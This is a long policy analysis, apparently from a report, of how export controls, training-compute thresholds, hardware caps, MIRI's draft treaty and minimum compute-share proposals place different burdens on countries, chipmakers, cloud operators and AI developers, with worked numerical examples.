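| MI325X | 37,800 | 49,900 | under 246 |
| B200 | 21,900 | 49,900 | 176 |
| B300 | 14,600 | 33,300 | 117 |

A country that filled its TPP cap with H200s would have had 50% more 8-bit speed and twice the memory bandwidth of one that bought B300s. The B300 buyer would have had an advantage only in 4-bit work and in electricity use, with servers drawing about 28 megawatts compared with 64 for the H200s. A cap of 50,000 chips would have favored the B300 buyer instead, allowing it 2.7 billion TPP, 3.4 times the actual cap.

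BIS seems to have based these limits on numbers of H100s. The cap is within a quarter of a percent of 50,000 H100s, and the rule's other main figures, such as 26.9 million, 253 million and 633 million TPP, equal almost exactly 1,700, 16,000 and 40,000 H100s. Because BIS wrote the limits in TPP, each would have allowed fewer chips with every new generation. BIS presumably intended this, but a country that waited until 2027 to buy would have received far fewer chips than one that bought in 2025.

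The rule restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A country at its cap could have trained such a model itself if it had put all its chips in one cluster, though in practice many buyers would have shared them. The 49,900 H100s allowed under the cap could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at their peak 8-bit rate, or in about two months at 16 bits and 40% of peak.

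#### A large country and a small one

India, with about 1.45 billion people, and Estonia, with about 1.4 million, would each have had a cap of 790 million TPP. At the cap, India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people and Estonia one for every 28 people.

How much each country loses depends on what it would otherwise have bought. Suppose that without the rule, Indian buyers would have acquired 200,000 H100s by the end of 2027 and Estonian buyers 5,000. The cap would block three-quarters of India's purchases and none of Estonia's. If both governments obtained the doubled cap, India would lose half of its purchases, and Estonia's would not change.

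A different unit would barely change this result. India's demand would exceed Estonia's in chips, memory bandwidth, watts or dollars, so any equal cap would limit India first. A cap that grew with population or economic output would have helped India, but that changes the allocation rule rather than the unit.

Setting caps by country would also have favored groups of small countries over single large ones. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which together have about six million people, would have had three caps totaling 2.37 billion TPP, while India would have had one. Within the European Union, only ten member states were on the list of allies. A buyer in Warsaw would have had to share a national cap that did not apply to a competitor in Berlin.

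#### The exemption for small orders

The rule let each buyer outside the restricted countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for about 1,700 H100s or 498 B300s. The supplier had to ship directly to the buyer, and the buyer had to certify that its purchases from all suppliers stayed within the limit.

Because BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the national cap, these small orders would not have used any of it. Thirty buyers that each used the full exemption for one year would have brought in 807 million TPP, more than their country's entire three-year cap. The exemption therefore favoured countries with many medium-sized buyers, such as universities, hospitals and start-ups. A country whose demand came from one large cloud company could use the exemption only once a year.

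#### Approved companies and the 25% and 7% limits

Large data-centre operators could avoid the national cap by becoming "validated end users". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips sent to approved companies would not count towards the cap of the country where they were installed. To be approved, a company had to meet a demanding American standard for cloud security and pass checks on its ownership, staff and suppliers, among other requirements.

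An approved company from a middle-tier country received its own allowance in each country. This allowance rose eightfold, from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000) in 2027. BIS based these amounts on the clusters it thought companies would need to train the most advanced models, with a lag of about 12 months. The national cap stayed flat, so by 2027 a single approved company could have held 6.4 times as much in a country as all of that country's licensed buyers without approval combined. Several approved companies could each have had the full allowance in the same country. Middle-tier companies that could afford the security requirements would therefore have lost much less than smaller ones that needed more than the exempt amount.

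Under the rule, approved companies from the United States and its allies could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, so a French company could place a larger share of its computing power in Germany than an American company could.

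Percentage limits favour companies that are already large. Under the 7% limit, a company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in a middle-tier country, more than that country's own cap allowed, while a company with 100,000 could have placed 7,000. The 7% limit equals the country's cap of 790 million TPP for a company with 11.3 billion TPP, or about 713,000 H100s.

Measuring these percentages in TPP matters when a company owns several kinds of chip. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B300s, which total 6.98 billion TPP. Its 7% share is 489 million TPP, enough for 30,900 H100s or 9,050 B300s. If the rule had counted chips, the share would have been 14,000 chips of either kind. The TPP rule therefore encourages the company to send its older chips to middle-tier countries and keep the newer ones at home or in allied countries.

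None of these limits took effect in practice. Companies had until May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The burdens on India, Poland and others remained hypothetical, although some buyers may have changed their plans during the four months when they expected the caps to apply.

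### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its restrictions on exporting some advanced chips to China itself. It had previously presumed that it would deny applications for such exports. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and if the exporter meets several further conditions.

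Nvidia's H200 is about a quarter below both thresholds. AMD's MI325X is only 81 TPP below the first, and BIS probably set that threshold to include the chip, since the rule names it as an example. A slightly lower threshold of 20,000 TPP would have excluded AMD's chip without affecting Nvidia's.

A chip has to meet both limits, which puts designs with high memory bandwidth at a disadvantage. An inference chip with 10,000 TPP and 8,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would fail, even though it has less arithmetic speed than an H200. It would easily qualify under a threshold in TPP alone.

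#### Product shipped and aggregate TPP

Eligible chips also face a volume limit, which BIS words in two ways. In the preamble, which explains the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of "the total product shipped" to American customers for use in the United States. The operative text, which has legal force, limits the aggregate TPP exported to China and Macau to 50% of the aggregate TPP shipped to American customers "for the same advanced computing commodities".

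For a single product, the two versions give the same result:

chips to China × TPP per chip ≤ 0.5 × chips to US customers × TPP per chip

TPP per chip appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If American customers have received 100,000 H200s, China may receive 50,000. A limit measured in memory bandwidth or watts would allow the same number.

A chip count and a TPP limit would give different results if an exporter could pool different products in one application. Suppose a maker has sold American customers 100,000 chips of 15,832 TPP and 100,000 of 8,000 TPP. A pooled chip count would let it send China 100,000 of the stronger chip. A pooled TPP limit would allow only about 75,300, and separate limits for each product would allow 50,000. The words "same advanced computing commodities" suggest separate limits. BIS also identifies a commodity by its TPP, memory bandwidth, connection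 speed, memory capacity and peak power. A maker that changed one of these specifications might create a new product with no American sales to count toward its limit.

#### A limit that depends on American sales

Since the unit cancels out, each maker's allowance depends on how many of the same chips it has sold in the United States. Suppose Nvidia has shipped a million H200s there and AMD 50,000 MI325Xs. Nvidia could then send 500,000 chips to China and AMD 25,000. Because AMD's chip is faster, its 25,000 chips count as about 33,000 in the H200-equivalents that CNAS uses to estimate these exports, but that is still only about a fifteenth of Nvidia's allowance.

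A company with no American customers has no allowance, however good its chip. A chip that its maker sold only in China would also have none.

BIS also compares shipments of each product to China only with American shipments of the same product. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s and a million B300s to American customers, the total would be 69.8 billion TPP. China could receive 500,000 H200s, or 7.9 billion TPP, which is about 11% of the American total. A limit of 50% of all the TPP that Nvidia shipped in the United States would have allowed 2.2 million H200s. Comparing product by product therefore burdens Chinese buyers much more than the 50% figure suggests.

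The American side of the comparison covers all sales from the product's launch to the date of the licence application, which helps a chip that has been on the market for years. But as American customers switch to newer models, the older chip's Chinese allowance stops growing. Chinese buyers would then have to switch to another eligible product or go without, unless BIS raised the thresholds.

Other conditions could restrict exports before a maker reached 50%. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. These requirements protect American customers in a shortage, when a percentage limit alone would still let a maker send chips abroad. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test each shipment, although it may test only a sample.

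Among Chinese companies, the rule favours those that want to use the chips in China. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company seeks the same H200s for a data centre in a third country. It also presumes denial for re-exports, so the new route is open only to shipments from the United States.

### The March 2026 proposal for 75,000 chips per buyer

According to press reports in March 2026, American officials considered a further limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer. AMD's MI325 would have counted towards the same total.

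This would have been a simple chip count, so a buyer could get more computing power by choosing the stronger chip:

- 75,000 H200s: about 1,187 million TPP
- 75,000 MI325Xs: about 1,569 million TPP

A limit of 75,000 chips allows a buyer about 382 million more TPP in MI325Xs than in H200s, a 32% difference equal to another 24,100 H200s. If officials had instead set the limit at the TPP of 75,000 H200s, a buyer could have had only about 56,800 MI325Xs.

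A chip count would therefore have favoured AMD. A buyer that expected to reach the limit would have had reason to buy MI325Xs, even if each one cost more. Nvidia would have kept its advantage with buyers that depended on its software, and with those that wanted far fewer than 75,000 chips, because the limit would not have affected them.

The two volume limits would have applied together. If ten Chinese companies had each wanted their full 75,000 H200s, Nvidia could have supplied all 750,000 only after shipping 1.5 million H200s to American customers. To supply the same number of MI325Xs, AMD would have had to sell 1.5 million of them in the United States. AMD's advantage under the chip count would have been of little use if its American sales were too small to let it fill the orders.

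The proposal was generous compared with the previous year's limits. One Chinese buyer with 75,000 H200s would have had 50% more TPP than the AI Diffusion Rule allowed all licensed buyers in India combined. With 75,000 MI325Xs, it would have had almost twice that limit. The comparison is imperfect because India could also have obtained chips outside that limit, through small orders and approved companies, and because Chinese buyers would have needed a licence for every shipment.

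A limit per buyer favours large buyers less than a national quota would, because the biggest company cannot buy the whole quota. But it gives companies a reason to buy through several subsidiaries, so its effect would have depended on whether officials counted a corporate group as one buyer.

The proposal does not seem to have become a published rule. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Katten, describes only a limited case-by-case route for direct sales of lower-performance chips to China and Macau, and mentions no limit per buyer. BIS could still impose such a limit as a condition of individual licences without having to announce it.

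### The November 2026 remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this by requiring foreign data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries to obtain a licence if they provide more than 12 million TPP. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already provided more than that had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

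An operator crosses the threshold with its 758th H100 or H200, its 574th MI325X, its 334th B200 or its 223rd B300, according to the National Law Review's conversion. Nvidia also sells its newer chips in racks of 72, and an operator can have at most four racks of B200s or three racks of B300s without crossing the threshold.

Because TPP counts the B300 by its 4-bit speed, an operator that has switched to B300s can offer less 8-bit capacity below the threshold than a competitor that still rents out H200s.

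The new threshold equals just under 1 megawatt of H200 servers or about 0.4 megawatts of B300 servers. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site would have about ten times the new threshold if filled with H200 servers and about 24 times if filled with B300 servers. But the 10-megawatt figure applied to a whole site, while the new threshold counts only what restricted companies can use.

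WilmerHale considers the threshold "notably low" and points out that the small-order exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule was more than twice as large. However, the exemption applied to what one owner bought in a year, so an owner could build up 80.7 million TPP over three years. The new threshold applies to the capacity that customers can use, regardless of when the operator bought the chips.

The threshold is low compared with what a frontier training run needs. At their peak 8-bit rate, 757 H100s would take more than two years to perform 10^26 operations. But the threshold does not limit a customer's total, so a Chinese company could rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle, however, to use the combined chips for a single training run.

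#### Whose access counts

The law firms' summaries of the threshold differ. Katten describe it as 12 million TPP for "a" company from a restricted country, while WilmerHale describe it as the total that all such companies receive. If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, each has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 79 million, more than six times the limit. The total is the safer reading for an operator, but it is much harsher on large public clouds with many small Chinese customers.

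According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is from another country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. TPP is hard to apply here because if a developer rents 50,000 H100s and serves all its clients from the same pool, no particular chips belong to the Chinese client. An operator could count the whole pool or only the share that the client used, and the first total could be above the threshold while the second is below it.

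#### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are digitally connected, even if they are far apart and have no dedicated cable between them.

A cloud company might have 20 linked sites, each of which rents 100 B200s to Chinese companies. Each site would provide 3.6 million TPP, but the network would provide 72 million, six times the threshold. Twenty independent companies with one such site each would all stay below it. The rule therefore burdens large networks more than separate operators that together sell the same capacity.

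Operators with one large cluster for a Chinese customer are likely to reach the threshold first. Katten also names resellers whose final customers are unclear, affiliates under Chinese control, and companies that combine capacity across several campuses. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted companies from the rest. That could help if the separated part is small, but the operator would lose some of the efficiency of a shared network.

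Small data centres may need a licence under an older control. BIS says this control, from 2023, applies when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power. A site with 100 H100s could need a licence if it rented 51 of them to one restricted Chinese company, although those 51 chips total only 0.8 million TPP. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 40,000 to the same company and stay below 50%, but it would exceed the new threshold by a factor of more than 50.

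In a data centre of 24 million TPP, or about 1,516 H100s, a single Chinese customer reaches the 50% limit and the 12 million TPP limit at the same point. In smaller centres the customer reaches the 50% limit first, and in larger ones the 12 million TPP limit. BIS maintains that the 50% test has always applied, so some operators may have broken it without knowing. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

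#### Exemptions by place, owner and use

The rule favours operators of data centres inside the United States. It covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips in those data centres, as the National Law Review notes. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement, but an operator in Germany would need a licence to provide the same number. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

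American companies have an advantage under another part of the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved parties. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Malaysian cloud company even if that company has no Chinese customers, but can supply an American-owned competitor in Malaysia without one if it files the reports.

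BIS also exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", software that ranks products or posts for users of shops and social media. The exemption has no TPP limit. A Chinese retailer could use thousands of H100s abroad to rank its products, but if it also used those chips to write product descriptions, all the chips would count. Katten warn that the rule's preamble seems to give operators of such systems only 90 days before they too need a licence, and advise companies to confirm the exemption before relying on it.

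#### The government's reasons and the objections

BIS argues that access to this much computing power could help restricted countries train and run advanced models for military and intelligence purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using rented chips to get round existing limits on chip sales. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made the same argument in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Both statements give reasons to limit remote access, but neither explains why the limit should be 12 million TPP.

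The early objections come mainly from law firms that advise the affected companies. The firms criticise the low threshold and the work needed to find out who uses a data centre. A supplier now has to examine its customer's customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. This favours operators with a few well-documented customers over those that rent to many small ones or sell through intermediaries, even if both provide the same TPP to Chinese companies.

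WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal power to regulate rented computing. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. If a court agreed with this objection, the rule could fail whatever unit it used. Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The consultation closes on 19 January 2027.

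## Units for developers: operations, training runs and shares of compute

Governments can also limit what developers do with their chips. They can cap the operations used in one training run or in a year, or require that some share of a company's computing power go to a given purpose. The burden then depends on how much hardware a developer has and how it builds and sells its models.

### The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

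The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists the developer's resulting duties: notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission applies it to models that can generate language, for example. Developers whose models pass only this lower threshold have lighter duties, such as complying with copyright law.

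Both thresholds are in force. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for other AI systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

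The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that has raised billions but has no revenue could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and avoid those duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 and asks Congress to base a national law on what they have in common.

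The tenfold gap between the European threshold and the American states' threshold matters most to developers just behind the leaders. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American one of 10^26. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* also puts a model by the French company Mistral above 10^25. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, 3,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about 98 days, while 10^26 operations in the same time would require 30,000.

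Developers estimate their own totals, either from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture. The usual rule of thumb for architecture is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 and matches the Austrian estimate. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 might thus have used 1.04 × 10^25 without knowing that it had crossed the line.

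A fixed threshold also reaches more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues would rather set the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and raise it as leading developers train larger ones. This would spare smaller developers, even those whose models had become as capable as the ones the law was first meant to cover.

### What the total includes

Under the European guidelines, developers count all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This includes pre-training (the long first phase on general data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Erben and colleagues likewise recommend counting everything unless a specific exclusion applies.

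Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. A model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well, so most of the operations can go into making attempts. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, while learning from one takes about 6. If the model learns from one in ten attempts, making the attempts takes about 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in learning, or about 77% of the total.

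Suppose this developer used 6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and the same number for reinforcement learning. Its total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the European threshold. If only the learning steps counted, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24, and the developer would be exempt. A narrow definition therefore favours companies that rely on reinforcement learning over those that use the same amount of compute for pre-training.

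Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Counting the operations used to generate it will put few developers over a compute threshold. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token needs about 4 × 10^23 operations to generate a trillion tokens, which is 4% of the European threshold.

Training the model that wrote the data took much more computation. A developer can benefit from that computation through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's output. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports IFP's estimates that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months over China, and that distillation recovers about half of it. If developers had to add the stronger model's training to their own totals, almost any model distilled from a frontier system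 would exceed 10^25 operations. If they don't have to, an operations threshold favours developers that use distillation over the companies that trained the stronger models.

When a company modifies someone else's model, the Commission generally presumes that it has become the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This favours companies that build on the largest models, because the threshold rises with the original's training compute. The threshold is about 1.27 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3 405B, but only 10^24 for a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama without reaching the threshold, but if it used the same amount to train its own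 model, it would take on the full systemic-risk duties.

A company that cannot find out the original total uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original developer had used 3 × 10^26 operations and kept the figure secret, the company would become a provider, with all the systemic-risk duties, after a thirtieth of the computation that the normal test allows.

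Failed runs and small experiments usually contribute nothing to a released model's parameters, so a per-model threshold leaves them out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating developers as entities, using a trigger such as total annual spending on AI research or total compute. Suppose one company trains a single model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a year and does little else, while another uses 10^26 operations on hundreds of experiments and models, none above 8 × 10^24. The European threshold applies only to the first company, while an annual threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations per company would apply only to the second.

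A training total also leaves out the operations that a model performs for its users. This matters more now that developers improve answers by letting a model reason for longer. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference in deployment from inference inside a laboratory's training programme. Inference during training can count towards the European total, as in the reinforcement-learning example, but inference in deployment does not. A developer that trains a modest model and uses a lot of compute on each answer therefore has an advantage over one that trains a larger model to give equally good answers quickly.

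### Operations and precision

An operations limit treats an 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation alike, whereas a hardware cap in TPP allows more operations to developers who can work at low precision:

trillions of operations per second = TPP ÷ bit length

This holds wherever a chip reaches its full TPP at the precision in use. Under a cap of 158 million TPP, which is equal to 10,000 H100s, developers could do the following:

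| Precision | Peak operations per second | Days to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^18 | 29 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^19 | 15 |
| 4-bit (about 2,900 B300s) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 7 |

Two developers with the same 10,000 H100s would comply equally with the cap, but one that trains at 8 bits could perform about twice as many operations in a month as one that trains at 16 bits. The gain is somewhat smaller in practice because developers keep some sensitive steps at higher precision. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to the best chips, trained its V3 model largely at 8 bits.

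Under a cap of 10^25 operations per run, the 8-bit developer would finish in half the time but could do no more training than its 16-bit competitor. If 8-bit training needs 5% more operations to reach the same quality, the 8-bit developer would get about 5% less from its allowance than its competitor under the operations cap, but about 90% more under the TPP cap.

A regulator could remove this difference by multiplying each operation by its bit length before adding up the total. A run of 10^25 operations at 16 bits would then count as 1.6 × 10^26, the same as a run of 2 × 10^25 operations at 8 bits. But the regulator would need to know the precision used in each part of the run, which is not necessary for a simple count of operations.

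### Caps on operations and caps on hardware

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run as figures in regulatory proposals. A cluster at the FLOP/s limit contains about 101,000 H100s, counted at their 16-bit speed, and at full speed it would reach the training-run limit in 28 hours. An owner of 3,000 H100s could reach only the training-run limit.

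Research on better methods uses a different mix of operations and hardware than training a finished model does. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked how much of this research would have been possible under each kind of cap. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. He then estimated the total operations in the experiments behind each innovation and the speed of the hardware, where the paper that introduced it gave enough information.

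Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Several were faster ways to carry out the same mathematics, so their inventors did not have to train whole models to test them, but they did need enough hardware to try them at scale. Four of Barnett's examples show how differently the two kinds of cap can work:

| Innovation | Operations | Hardware speed (trillions of operations per second) |
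|---|---|---|
| Transformer (the basic design of today's language models) | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way to keep values in a stable range) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute part of the Transformer) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (a way to spread training over many chips) | negligible | 50,000 |

A cap of 10^20 total operations would have ruled out the published experiments for RMSNorm and FlashAttention but allowed those for ZeRO. A hardware cap of eight H100s, or about 7,900 trillion operations per second, would have allowed the RMSNorm and FlashAttention experiments but ruled out those for ZeRO. Operations caps thus burden researchers who run long experiments on a few chips, while hardware caps burden those who need many chips briefly, as large laboratories do when they work on parallel training.

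Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a strict cap, whether it limited researchers to the total operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

Barnett acknowledges that the study covers only published pre-training work used in five open models, which excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also counts only the experiments in the papers, which can leave out earlier failures. If nine failed projects of 5 × 10^20 operations each preceded one success of the same size, the search took 5 × 10^21 operations. Under Barnett's example cap of 10^21 operations a month, that search would last five months,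 even though the successful project alone fits within one month's budget.

Other limitations of the study make caps look more harmful than they would be. Researchers under a cap would stop bad experiments sooner and choose projects that need less computation. Under a hardware cap, they could also run their chips for longer. At 40% of peak, eight H100s perform about 8 × 10^21 operations in a month, eight times Barnett's example budget.

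Even so, Barnett's evidence does not fully support his conclusion about rival countries. It shows that a developer with little hardware could have made many of the discoveries, but not that it would make as many as a developer with a great deal. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements faster, and adds that American laboratories can run more experiments. Barnett also finds that, among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the compute needed grew 2.5-fold per year. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical one would take 10^24 operations, and the typical hardware would equal about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels would affect many more researchers.

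### Effective compute

Every limit on raw operations favours developers with efficient methods. Barnett describes Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 as the leading open models at their release. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, while training Llama 3 405B took almost four times the threshold.

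Effective compute adjusts for this by multiplying raw operations by an efficiency factor. If the two models were equally capable, DeepSeek's factor would be about 11.5 relative to Meta's, and both models would have an effective compute of 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek would lose the advantage it has under a raw count. DeepSeek's own skill would not account for all of that factor, since its model came out five months later and could draw on methods others had published.

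"Effective training compute" has more than one meaning, and the burden depends on which one a rule adopts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) defines it as raw compute multiplied by growth factors for algorithms, data and hardware that all developers share. Because the factors are the same for everyone, their growth lowers the threshold in raw operations but doesn't remove any difference between efficient and inefficient developers. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2024 would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 in 2025 and 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, and each reduction would bring in smaller developers.

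Al Ramiah and colleagues propose to set such reductions by testing models. Regulators would lower the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors needed. This would burden a company that used older methods as soon as a competitor found better ones, even if the company could not copy them.

A rule needs a separate factor for each developer to remove the advantage of an efficient one. A regulator could test the finished model, estimate how many operations a reference method would have needed to reach the same score, and count that number against the developer. This works for duties that begin before release but badly for a ceiling on training itself, because a developer would learn that it had exceeded the ceiling only after paying for the training run. A developer can estimate raw operations before training starts, so a ceiling on raw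 operations avoids this problem.

The choice of test also matters a great deal. Fogelson and colleagues show that on many tests with a maximum score, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so small differences in score near the top of the scale correspond to large differences in effective compute. A model with an error rate of 1% would count for about 90 times as much as one with 2%. Even a fall from 2% to 1.9%, which could be due to chance, would raise the developer's charge by about 40%. A harder test with more room for improvement would reduce this problem, but regulators would have to keep replacing it as models improved.

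### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has drafted an international agreement that sets limits in both operations and hardware. Countries in a coalition would move their AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor their use. No training run could exceed 10^24 operations, and no unmonitored facility could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

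The two limits burden different groups. The training limit falls mainly on frontier developers and would cap their training runs at a tenth of the European threshold. It would have stopped Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The cluster limit matters little to frontier developers, since their chips would be in monitored centres anyway, but it affects universities, hospitals and small companies with their own servers. These organisations would have to accept monitoring or keep fewer chips in each place.

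The definition of an H100-equivalent matters at this scale. A research group with two eight-H100 servers would be exactly at the limit. A group with a single eight-chip B300 server would be above it, whether equivalence was based on TPP or 8-bit speed. A facility could hold 106 of Nvidia's weaker H20s if equivalence was based on TPP, but only 13 if it was based on memory bandwidth.

One reader objected that the cluster limit of 16 H100s was too low. He assumed that the largest current training runs use 5 × 10^26 operations and that each H100 runs at 50% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen H100s would then need 1,981 years for such a run, far longer than the agreement was likely to last. He proposed a limit of 64 H100s instead, which would keep a hidden cluster about 50 years away from a frontier model even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Another reader added that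 16 chips would not have enough memory for a frontier training run.

The authors replied that the objection used the wrong target. The agreement's limit is 10^24 operations, 500 times lower than the runs in the reader's calculation, and the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as he had assumed. With those figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds

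Sixty-four H100s would take six months to reach 10^24 operations. The reply is convincing if that is the right limit, because a larger hidden cluster could soon exceed it. Anyone who thinks that only frontier-sized runs are dangerous will still find the cluster limit too strict. The two sides mostly disagree about how much training is safe, which determines how many chips each would permit. The answer also depends on precision, since a hidden cluster working at 16 bits would take four years.

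Neither limit would stop most research on algorithms. Half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could have developed at least those. Barnett therefore recommends combining compute caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety work

A rule can also restrict how a developer divides its compute without limiting the total. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), a proposal for the AI Futures Project, would require American companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers, and at least 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Outside auditors would check the division. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training stronger models in secret.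 The percentages are examples, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast capabilities were improving.

Like an equal percentage cut, minimum shares preserve the ratio between large and small companies, as long as each has enough customers. A company with a million H100s could use 50,000 as it liked, and one with 100,000 could use 5,000. A company with few customers is worse off. Suppose two companies have 100,000 H100s each, but the second has only enough demand to occupy 30,000, and the rule applies to the chips in use:

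| Use of chips | Company with enough customers | Company with few customers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Published safety work | 25,000 | 10,700 |
| Everything else | 5,000 | 2,100 |
| Idle | 0 | 57,100 |

The second company must leave more than half of its chips idle. If the shares applied to all the chips it owned, it could comply only by cutting prices to attract customers or getting rid of hardware. A laboratory that does only research could not operate any of its chips under either version.

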